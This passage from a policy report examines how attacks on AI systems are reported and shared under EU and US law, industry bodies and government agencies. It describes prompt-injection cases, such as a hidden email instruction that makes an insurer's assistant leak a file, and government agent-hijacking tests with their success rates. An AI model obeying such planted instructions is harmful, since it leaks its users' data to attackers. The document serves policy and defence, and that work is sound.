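The White House is trying to limit such laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single federal law. Both states have prepared for a partial replacement, since each can accept compliance with suitable federal reporting rules in place of its own.

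### Four attacks under each rule

The table below applies the rules to four attacks. In the first, somebody posts a working jailbreak online, and nobody is known to have used it for harm. In the second, a prompt injection leaks the files of a few hundred customers. In the third, a thief copies a frontier model's weights. In the fourth, a developer discovers poisoned training data before the resulting model has harmed anyone. The answers assume that each law covers the organisation concerned.

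| Rule | Jailbreak posted online | Customer data leaked | Weights stolen | Poisoned data found in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Yes, unless the risk to people is unlikely | Only if personal data leaks too | No |
| NIS2 or DORA | No | If significant or major | If significant or major | Perhaps, under NIS2 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Unclear | Probably, if the flaw is in a covered product | Unclear | Unclear |
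| Article 55 with code | No | If the breach is "serious" | Yes, within 5 days | No |
| Article 73 | No | Only if it violates rights on a large scale | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Only if death or injury results | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Probably as in California | No |
| US critical infrastructure act | No | If substantial, once a rule applies | If substantial, once a rule applies | Probably not |

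No row has a clear "yes" for the jailbreak. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability is unsettled, and the same question affects whether it should get a CVE identifier. The act also applies only to products, and a chatbot that people use through a website may not count as one.

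Data protection law makes the leak the best-covered case. American states also have their own breach laws, and California amended its law in 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB446*, 2025). But breach notices go to data protection officials or the people affected, who may have no reason to ask how the model was tricked. A report that "an email led to unauthorised disclosure" could satisfy a privacy regulator without explaining anything about the prompt injection.

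Reporting rules differ most on stolen model weights. A developer that has signed the EU code must report a theft to EU authorities within five days, even if the thief has done nothing with the model. California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, would not require the developer to report that same theft.

The poisoning is what the EU code calls a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers don't have to report near misses separately. They include data on a near miss when they report a serious incident that seems connected to it, so the AI Office would learn of the poisoning only after such an incident. NIS2 might require a report, because it covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption, but only if tampering with a training set counts as compromising the company's data.

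### Below the threshold

Most of the attacks described in earlier sections would fall below these thresholds. Neither EchoLeak nor the Inception jailbreak had a known victim. The campaigns to copy Claude's abilities did not involve access to the stored weights, so they don't fit the EU code's definition of stolen weights. Anthropic chose to publicize them, but a developer could probably keep such a campaign quiet.

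California's threshold is especially high. If a hidden instruction tricked the payment agents of 9,000 companies into sending $100,000 each to a thief, the total loss of $900 million would still be too small. A fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count toward the total, because a California State Assembly analysis of the bill excludes loss of equity value from property damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also notes the high threshold and adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

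The EU's thresholds are lower but harder to apply. Under the draft guidance, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price and leave the property unfit for its purpose. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible, as when an attack destroys patient records that nobody can restore. If a prompt injection made a hospital's agent delete its records, the incident would therefore not be reportable if a backup could restore them, even though the same attack might work on another hospital. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already identified judging seriousness uniformly as a central difficulty of the law.

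Reporting thresholds based on harm also delay warnings. If someone posts a jailbreak in March and a criminal first uses it in July, the developer could warn others in March, but any legal duty to report would begin only after the jailbreak had caused harm.

### The voluntary records

Public databases accept many of the incidents that reporting laws don't cover. But their editors can't demand logs or compel anyone to report, and most databases depend on what journalists and researchers have already published.

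The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually with a link to a news article. Editors check whether the report meets the database's definition of an incident, then either create a new incident or add the article to an existing one. They can judge whether a source seems credible but rarely have access to the AI system's records, so an entry confirms only that someone made an allegation, not that the allegation is true.

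The OECD's monitor relies much more on automation. Software searches the world's news for articles about harm from AI, groups those on the same event and classifies them. It covers far more news than volunteers could read, but the classification can go wrong. The Commission's draft quotes the OECD's definitions, under which an "incident" has caused actual harm and a "hazard" could cause it. The monitor filed the Gemini case as an incident, but it looks more like a hazard under these definitions.

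AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records weaknesses rather than incidents. Contributors describe how a particular model fails, with evidence such as test results, and editors review the entries. The database also covers bias and poor performance, so many entries involve no attacker.

MITRE ATLAS is the only one of the four devoted to attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, created it with Microsoft and others. ATLAS breaks attacks down into techniques, such as poisoning training data or gaining access to a model, and illustrates them with case studies, including the corruption of Tay. MITRE's staff review the case studies. Some describe real attackers, while others describe exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that it was possible.

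In 2024 MITRE added a scheme for sharing incidents that companies don't want to publish. An organisation submits a description of an attack, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with a trusted group of participants. This could bring in cases that never reach the press, such as the theft of the settlement file. But the insurer would have to volunteer the information and complete ATLAS's unusually long form. FLARE-AI would let the insurer send one report to several of these bodies.

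The totals in these collections don't measure how often people attack AI systems. Searching the general databases for deliberate harm also returns fraud with cloned voices and faked pictures of politicians, in which AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target. The ATLAS case studies include demonstrations as well as attacks on real victims. Counting the real attacks on AI would require reading each entry, and most supposed attacks may turn out to be something else, as the survey by Grosse and colleagues showed.

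Press coverage distorts the counts further. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed in one year and journalists cover 2% of them, adding 20 entries to a database. The next year, successful attacks fall to 800, but AI has become a bigger story and journalists cover 5%, adding 40 entries. New entries double even though attacks have fallen by a fifth. Journalists also favour famous companies and colourful failures. A chatbot that insults customers makes a better story than an assistant that quietly forwards a file, and the file's owner has good reason not to tell a reporter.

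The databases still have some legal importance. Developers that sign the EU code agree to look for serious incidents in incident databases, research papers, social media, and police and media reports. A volunteer's entry about a company's model could therefore make the company aware of an incident and start its reporting period.

### Whether to require more reports

California's legislators made the main argument for mandatory reporting in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. The RubyGems case supports them, since outsiders revealed what the company had not reported. A regulator that receives reports from every developer could also spot a pattern that no single developer can see, which the Commission gives as the first purpose of Article 73. Act legal relays another of the Commission's arguments,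 that evidence of an incident is scattered and easily overwritten, so a company that knows it may have to report will keep better records before an incident happens.

The most common objection is the burden on companies. The consultancy RSM complains that the EU's reporting deadlines effectively require companies to identify, investigate and escalate an anomaly "within hours, not days", often on top of their duties under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR. The complaint about overlap is fair, but RSM overstates the urgency, since the shortest deadline in Article 73 is two days and the first report may be incomplete. A single form for all the authorities would reduce the burden more than a longer deadline would.

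The Commission worries about a flood of reports, and in its draft it defends the threshold as a way to spare authorities information that requires no action. If the law counted attempts, the service in the earlier example, whose detector caught 99 attacks a day, would file more than 36,000 reports a year. If 1% of those attacks succeeded, a duty limited to successful attacks would produce about 360. Most of these could go into a quarterly table of methods and numbers, with separate reports for attacks that exposed data or worked on many customers.

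Another worry is that attackers will learn from reports what works. California exempts developers' reports from public records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Secrecy addresses that worry, but it also prevents the insurer from learning anything useful from the report.

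A wider reporting duty could discourage monitoring. If the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an attack, a company that keeps few logs will notice fewer attacks and have less to report. Any new duty would therefore need minimum logging requirements, or it would place the greatest burden on the organisations that monitor most carefully.

These objections apply to reporting every jailbreak, but not to reporting every successful attack that crosses a security boundary. A developer that discovers stolen weights or deliberately poisoned training data knows it has a serious problem before anyone is hurt, and such discoveries should be rare enough to report individually. A law can cover incidents that are merely capable of causing harm, as NIS2 does. For prompt injections, a confidential report on the method would be more useful than proof of a particular loss, because the next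 victim needs to know how the attack worked.

The value of an incident report depends on who may read it. Under SB 53, California's officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not name other developers or the companies that use their models as recipients.

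## Sharing warnings between companies

The insurer's analysts know the wording of the hidden instruction and the address that received the settlement file. Other insurers could immediately search their own email for both, but the reports required by law go to authorities, who may not pass them on. Companies have to arrange to warn each other themselves, usually through a membership body such as an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The largest AI developers have had their own arrangement since March 2025. The US government has been planning an ISAC for AI since July 2025 but doesn't appear to have opened it.

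### How a warning travels

An ISAC depends mostly on its members to notice attacks. The insurer would probably belong to FS-ISAC, the centre for financial firms. The insurer's analyst would send the centre the malicious email, the hidden text, the outside address, the name of the assistant and an account of how the file got out, but not the file itself.

The centre's analysts remove whatever could identify the insurer or its customers, such as the mailbox that received the email and the claim number in the subject line. They also compare the report with others. If two members have reported the same outside address, the attack is probably aimed at more than one company.

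The centre then sends its members a warning, with a label showing who they may share it with. The usual labels range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. For example, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) about Chinese companies' extraction of American AI models is marked clear.

Members search their email for the hidden text and block the outside address. Those that use the same assistant can also restrict what it sends. Anyone who finds the email tells the centre, which updates the warning.

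Warnings prevent far more thefts when companies share them quickly. Suppose an attacker emails a different 20 of a centre's 200 members each day, and one email in ten succeeds. Over ten days the attacker steals from 20 companies. If every member blocks the attack at the end of the third day, the attacker has sent 60 emails and stolen from six companies, so the warning has prevented 14 thefts. If the first victim's lawyers take two weeks to approve the report, the warning arrives after all 20 thefts.

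Attacks on AI make it harder to decide what to put in a warning. If the warning lists the address and wording an attacker used, it can be out of date in minutes because the attacker can change both. A description of the method, such as white text that tells an assistant to load an external image, stays useful for longer but is harder to turn into a filter. For a jailbreak, the prompt itself is the most useful thing to share, but a recipient who leaks it gives attackers a working method. The evidence of model extraction is largely account and payment details, which a developer's lawyers may not want to give to a competitor.

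Recipients also need to know which warnings to read first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The scheme resembles CVSS, which scores ordinary software vulnerabilities out of ten.

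### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports an attack gains little from its own report, because its file has already been taken. It benefits when other companies report attacks, which they may do whether or not it reports its own.

Reporting also carries risks. A claimant who sues over the settlement file could demand the insurer's message to the centre as evidence that the insurer knew its assistant was unsafe. Removing the insurer's name may not protect its reputation if only three companies in the market are large enough to fit the description.

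Companies may also hold back warnings because they worry about regulators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The forum wants to keep voluntary sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, separate from incident reporting, which sends information one way to an authority after a qualifying event. It argues that sharing information shouldn't trigger a duty to report, or companies will limit what they share. The forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping that duty narrow. But the concern is reasonable where the reporting period starts as soon as a company becomes aware of an incident, since a competitor's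 warning could make it aware.

Competition law is a particular problem for AI developers, because there are few of them and they compete directly. Two developers that exchange the wording of a jailbreak are unlikely to get into legal trouble. If they agree to close the accounts of the same reseller, the reseller could accuse them of a boycott. If they agree to hold back new models until both have fixed a weakness, customers could complain that the developers have stopped competing.

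Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in March 2026 that cautious companies may not share warnings just because they think antitrust enforcers might act. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want a law to ensure that competition rules don't discourage legitimate work on AI security. It is hard to say how much sharing the uncertainty prevents, because companies rarely disclose what they decided not to share.

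According to ProMarket, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, opened an inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, including data sharing. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that companies also need to know what export controls allow them to share. He also asked for clarity about when information that companies voluntarily give to agencies could become public.

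### The 2015 Act

For ordinary cyberattacks, Congress addressed many of these worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing threat information with each other or the government. It exempts such exchanges from antitrust law and shields what companies give the government from public records requests. It also limits how regulators can use that information against the company that supplied it. In return, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

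Whether this covers attacks on AI depends on definitions that Congress wrote long before ChatGPT. They concern unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The stolen settlement file fits easily, because an outsider obtained confidential information without permission, even though the tool was a sentence in an email. Data poisoning probably fits too, since it damages a system's integrity, but the case is less clear when the developer chose to collect the poisoned web page.

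It is more doubtful that the Act covers jailbreaks. The user is allowed to use the chatbot and might not obtain anyone's data, and the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence. Extraction campaigns often involve business accounts and fraud, so that exclusion may not apply, but their coverage is also doubtful because the attackers receive answers that the system was built to give. The Act also doesn't permit competitors to organise boycotts or exchange customer lists, and a list of suspected accounts could look like a customer list.

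Senator Schiff's office (2026) goes further in its summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, stating that "no equivalent protection exists for AI threat-sharing". This seems too sweeping for prompt injection but fair for extraction, the summary's main subject. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would give AI developers an "affirmative defense" when they collaborate in good faith and only to address an AI security risk that the bill covers. A developer could therefore still be sued or investigated, and would have to show that it met those conditions. The 2015 Act's exemption is stronger because it makes the exchange itself lawful. The insurer would gain nothing directly from the bill, which protects developers.

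The 2015 Act has become unreliable because Congress has alternated between letting it lapse and renewing it briefly since its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, describes extensions to 30 January and then 30 September 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the next extension, to 11 December.

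The main obstacle to renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He objects to past work on disinformation by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for ten more years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. Starks (2026) notes in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill includes such an extension, but the Senate version doesn't.

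Another short renewal looks likely. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a bipartisan spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the Act again. Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate committee next year, which may make a longer renewal easier. The day before the bill was introduced, the White House told regulators to encourage companies to share more threat information voluntarily, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

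If the Act lapses, companies may still share warnings, but it won't protect them for anything they send after that. Their lawyers may want to read each message first, which takes days when an attack spreads in hours. The Act also can't protect anyone from European law. An insurer in the EU would rely on DORA, which expressly allows financial firms to exchange information about cyber threats.

### The developers' own agreement

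The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI developers founded in 2023 and still support. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most capable models.

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Members can share weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning. They can share threats, such as who may be trying to access or manipulate a model, and how. They can also share signs that a model has dangerous abilities, for example in developing biological weapons. Most attacks on AI systems could fall under the first two kinds. However, the forum concentrates on large risks to public safety and security, so members might not think a hidden instruction used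 to steal one insurer's file is important enough to pass on.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, so they couldn't use a competitor's report about a weakness to design a more attractive product. The forum's May paper lists nine permitted uses, including better detection, tests of models and plans for responding to incidents. Warning customers isn't on the list, although a generous reading of "incident response" might allow it. So Microsoft could learn from Google about a new kind of prompt injection and improve its filter without telling the insurer, which is a Microsoft customer.

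The Frontier Model Forum offers some evidence that its members use the agreement. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The paper published in May adds that this sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document specifies how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they did so, or which attacks the warnings stopped, so outsiders have to rely on the forum's own account.

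The evidence is better for model extraction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect attempts to copy their models. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese developers of such attempts. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies behind these campaigns spread their requests across several providers and routes so that no single one would notice, which makes sharing especially useful.

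The agencies' September warning names six Chinese developers, twice as many as Anthropic named in February. The longer list may be due to pooled evidence or to seven more months of monitoring. The sharing hasn't ended the campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes another attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, with the first activity in early July.

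The agreement leaves out most of the industry. The Inception jailbreak worked on products from eight companies, only five of which belong to the forum, so a warning shared only among members would not have reached DeepSeek, Mistral AI or X. The forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Including a Chinese developer would be awkward because members also exchange evidence about Chinese developers copying their models.

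Deployers, security companies and academic researchers are also outside the agreement. The forum says it started with its own members because they are the companies working most directly on technical solutions. Starting with them makes sense for a weakness that only retraining can reduce, but less sense for hidden instructions in email, where the insurer can act immediately by disconnecting a tool.

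Joining the forum also doesn't commit a company to reporting everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, quotes Amazon's commitment to use bodies such as the forum "to share threat patterns and indicators", and to share responses "where appropriate". The review gave Amazon 75% on this point, but a score for a written policy can't show what the company does when it finds an attack.

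### CISA's playbook

A company outside the forum can send its warning to the government. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for collaboration on AI cybersecurity, after two exercises in which officials and companies worked through imaginary incidents. CISA wrote it for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, but other companies can follow it.

The playbook explains what to send about an attack on an AI system or a newly found vulnerability, such as a description of what happened, the systems affected and any technical traces. It also explains what CISA will do with the report, which can include comparing it with information from other agencies, looking for a way to reduce the harm and warning other organisations. All of this is voluntary, and the playbook directs companies to the protections in the 2015 Act, so its appeal depends partly on Congress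 keeping those protections in place.

CISA doesn't appear to have published figures on how many companies have used the playbook or what warnings resulted. Its September advisory on extraction shows that it issues warnings about attacks on AI models, but doesn't show that the information came through the playbook. Many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the government, as Meserole pointed out, and may have little need for a playbook. It could matter more to a company like the insurer, which has no such contacts.

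### The planned AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a more permanent arrangement, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It would spread information about threats to AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", such as energy, water and finance. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would lead the centre, with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

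Officials were still discussing the center six months later, when the forum's agreement was almost a year old. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said on 3 February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was making its way through the government. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he knew of no completion date and that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. He also hoped to design the center well enough that industry wouldn't feel the need to set up a parallel group later.

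There has been no public sign of a launch since. In November, Geller noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that CISA had been missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, which suggests that the sharing centre may not be a priority.

A private body at Kennedy Space Center in Florida also uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the planned government centre described in the Action Plan.

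Some people in the field think the government should drop the plan. IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, responded to the Action Plan by arguing that AI is just one of many tools attackers use. Phishing is another, and it has no ISAC of its own. Existing centres already discuss AI threats and exchange warnings through a national council. They also know their own sectors, so they can tailor what they tell a hospital or a bank about the same attack. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that the government can already share any information it has about AI threats. Meserole similarly told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than founding new institutions. Both represent existing channels that a new centre might compete with.

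The argument is strongest for attacks carried out with AI. A bank that receives a convincing fraudulent email needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it. But the comparison with phishing treats AI as the attacker's tool, and in the insurer's case AI is the target. The White House task force may also be treating AI as the tool. In November it discussed how to get critical industries to report "AI-powered" attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). That term leaves out attacks on an AI system in which a person types the hidden instruction by hand.

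*AI Integrity*, a June 2026 paper on protecting models from sabotage, offers a reply to IT-ISAC but also criticises the government's plan. The proposed centre would serve industries that use AI but not the companies that build the most capable models. The paper therefore recommends a centre that connects frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies, so that each developer learns of attacks that others have seen.

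The insurer would need parts of both proposals. FS-ISAC could tell it that another insurer had received the same email, but probably couldn't explain why the model obeyed it. A club of developers could explain that, but may never hear about the stolen file. A formal link between the forum and the existing centres might fill this gap sooner than a new organisation could, provided the forum let its members' warnings reach deployers. If that fails, the case for a new centre becomes stronger.

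A government-backed centre would also need steady funding. The Center for Internet Security's information-sharing centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding and now has to operate without it (CIS, *'It's not over'*, 2026). Some would rather give AI a firmer place in the existing system. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that proposes making CISA the lead agency for a new AI sector and giving AI companies access to a range of federal services.

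### How experts rank sharing

Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness in the AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, who mostly work at RAND and the security company Irregular.

The researchers interviewed senior experts to collect possible priorities, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the most promising ones. A priority's importance is the average of the experts' ratings. Seven more experts judged the practical difficulty, and the researchers then assessed cost-effectiveness by combining importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing. "Cost" here includes the trouble of getting organisations to cooperate as well as money. Sharing may have dropped to sixth because it is difficult, because bodies such as the forum already do some of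 it, or both.

With only 14 participants, the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight. If one person raises a score by three points, the average rises by about 0.2, which could be enough to reorder close priorities. The category is also broad. It includes incident reports as well as warnings, and attacks using AI as well as attacks on it, so a high score doesn't show that the experts wanted a new centre for warnings about prompt injection.

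Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and two of the three own part of it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the method favoured the companies. The conflict of interest is most direct for another item on the list, specifications for top-tier red-teaming, which is close to what Irregular sells and ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular has a less obvious interest in companies sharing warnings for free.

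## Government bodies that test, advise and coordinate

A sharing centre can pass on only what its members choose to tell it. Some government agencies can gather information themselves, by testing models, spying on foreign attackers or ordering companies to answer questions. Their mandates differ so much that it helps to ask whether each one tests models, watches for attacks as they happen, receives reports, issues warnings and can compel anyone to act.

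### Three American agencies

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, set up an AI Security Center in 2023. The centre has since changed its name, as NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* shows. The NSA defines the centre's task as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That definition fits adversarial attacks well because it covers poisoned training data, hijacked agents and leaks. But the centre serves only the government's national security systems and military suppliers, so an ordinary insurer is outside its remit.

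In May 2026 the centre released security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, according to NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). A presidential memorandum gave the centre new tasks in June, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by an organisation that places technical experts in government jobs. The centre is to help willing companies resist model extraction, and this help may include joint red-team exercises, vetting staff and making data centres harder to break into.

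The NSA can see things that no developer can, such as a foreign group's messages, so it may learn of a planned attack before any classifier flags a prompt. It can't see the insurer's emails, though, and it may be slow to share a warning that would reveal how it got the information. The centre's place in the agency may also change. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the NSA would create five mission centres, one of them for AI, starting in October.

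The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and also tests foreign models, including DeepSeek V4. It doesn't monitor models in use. In June 2026, Horizon noted speculation that some of CAISI's testing would move to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for keeping that work in a civilian agency. Other NIST staff are writing "control overlays", which adapt the agency's general catalogue of security measures to AI systems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes these as a way to establish a security baseline.

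CISA is the closest of the three to a national security operations centre. It defends civilian federal agencies, coordinates security across 16 sectors such as energy and water, receives reports from companies and publishes warnings. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies but can't order a private company to disconnect an AI assistant.

CISA has also lost about a third of its staff and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (2026) in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, who said CISA would normally help policymakers understand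 new threats but lacked "the bench strength" to do so.

An American insurer might first deal with agencies other than these. The Treasury leads on security for the financial sector, and one of its offices shares threat information with firms and coordinates the response to incidents. The FBI handles the criminal investigation of a break-in.

### A government test of hijacked agents

In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests it ran with help from its British counterpart. The tests measured how easily hidden instructions could take over an agent, as happened to the insurer's assistant.

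They used AgentDojo, a free test environment from ETH Zurich, in which an agent does routine jobs in a simulated office, bank, travel service and messaging system. In each trial, the agent gets a legitimate task and has to read something that contains a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

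The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of trials. The testers then wrote new attacks for this particular model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked in 81% of trials. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent fairly safe, although the model was the same in both cases and only the attackers' effort had changed.

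The testers also repeated attacks, since trying again takes an attacker almost no effort. Over 25 attempts, the average success rate across five kinds of hidden instruction rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if the attempts had been independent, but presumably attacks nearly always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. The average therefore doesn't show whether the insurer's own use of the assistant is one of the weak situations, which is what the insurer most needs to know.

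CAISI applied similar methods to DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so it would be good for another organization to repeat the tests.

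The UK's AI Security Institute has also measured how long it takes to develop an attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a search for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, though they succeeded with every system they tested. Time is a useful measure for a monitoring team because longer experiments leave more evidence.

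All the models in these tests are now old, so the percentages do not show how well current products resist attack. The tests also measure resistance under controlled conditions, so a government cannot use the results to find out whether somebody is attacking an insurer today.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its stated job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups.

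The NSA, Commerce, the Treasury and CISA all have a part in AI security, so they badly need to coordinate. But the announcement of the White House AI task force didn't include CISA, the agency with the most experience of working with infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) pointed this out the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. By November, experts were telling Geller that the task force could struggle to work with those operators if it left CISA out. The administration doesn't appear to have publicly explained the absence. CISA's staff may be contributing out of public view, and the agency has formal roles in the president's other AI initiatives.

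Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Michael Rounds, a Republican, want the task force to include it. In a letter of 17 November, they urged Clayton to bring together CISA, NIST, AI developers, security companies and others, and to produce a plan that gives each agency specific responsibilities and deadlines (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

Most of the letter concerns attackers who use AI to find holes in ordinary software. One of its two priorities is more relevant to attacks on AI, because the senators also want NIST to write security standards for the AI agents that defenders use. These standards would limit what an agent can access, require continuous monitoring and cover the models and software that the agent depends on. The access limits would help against hidden instructions (prompt injection), which the letter never mentions. The insurer's assistant sorts email and isn't a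 defensive tool, so the standards would not cover it unless NIST wrote them more broadly.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run that office temporarily while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation as national cyber director. He still oversees the intelligence agencies. Having one person in charge of both may settle disputes between them faster, but it leaves him less time for each.

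The task force has no publicly known power to compel companies, and it has announced no testing or monitoring of its own.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main instructions on AI security are in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. This was about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

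The order gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose which partners get early access.

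This benchmark measures what a model can do to other systems. It doesn't measure what attackers can do to the model, as the hijacking test did, so a model could score low and still obey every hidden instruction it read. The order does give the models themselves some protection, since the government must follow cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements while it has access to them.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that the government could apply pressure in other ways. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the government relented weeks later. Horizon says Commerce used export controls that month to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, apparently in the same episode.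 Export controls can keep a dangerous model from foreign users, but they are a clumsy way to make a developer repair a filter or warn a customer.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to get data unlawfully. A prosecutor could plausibly apply this wording to prompt injection, since the thief who took the settlement file used the insurer's agent to get it, although the drafters probably had in mind criminals using their own agents.

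### Gold Eagle: what goes in and what comes out

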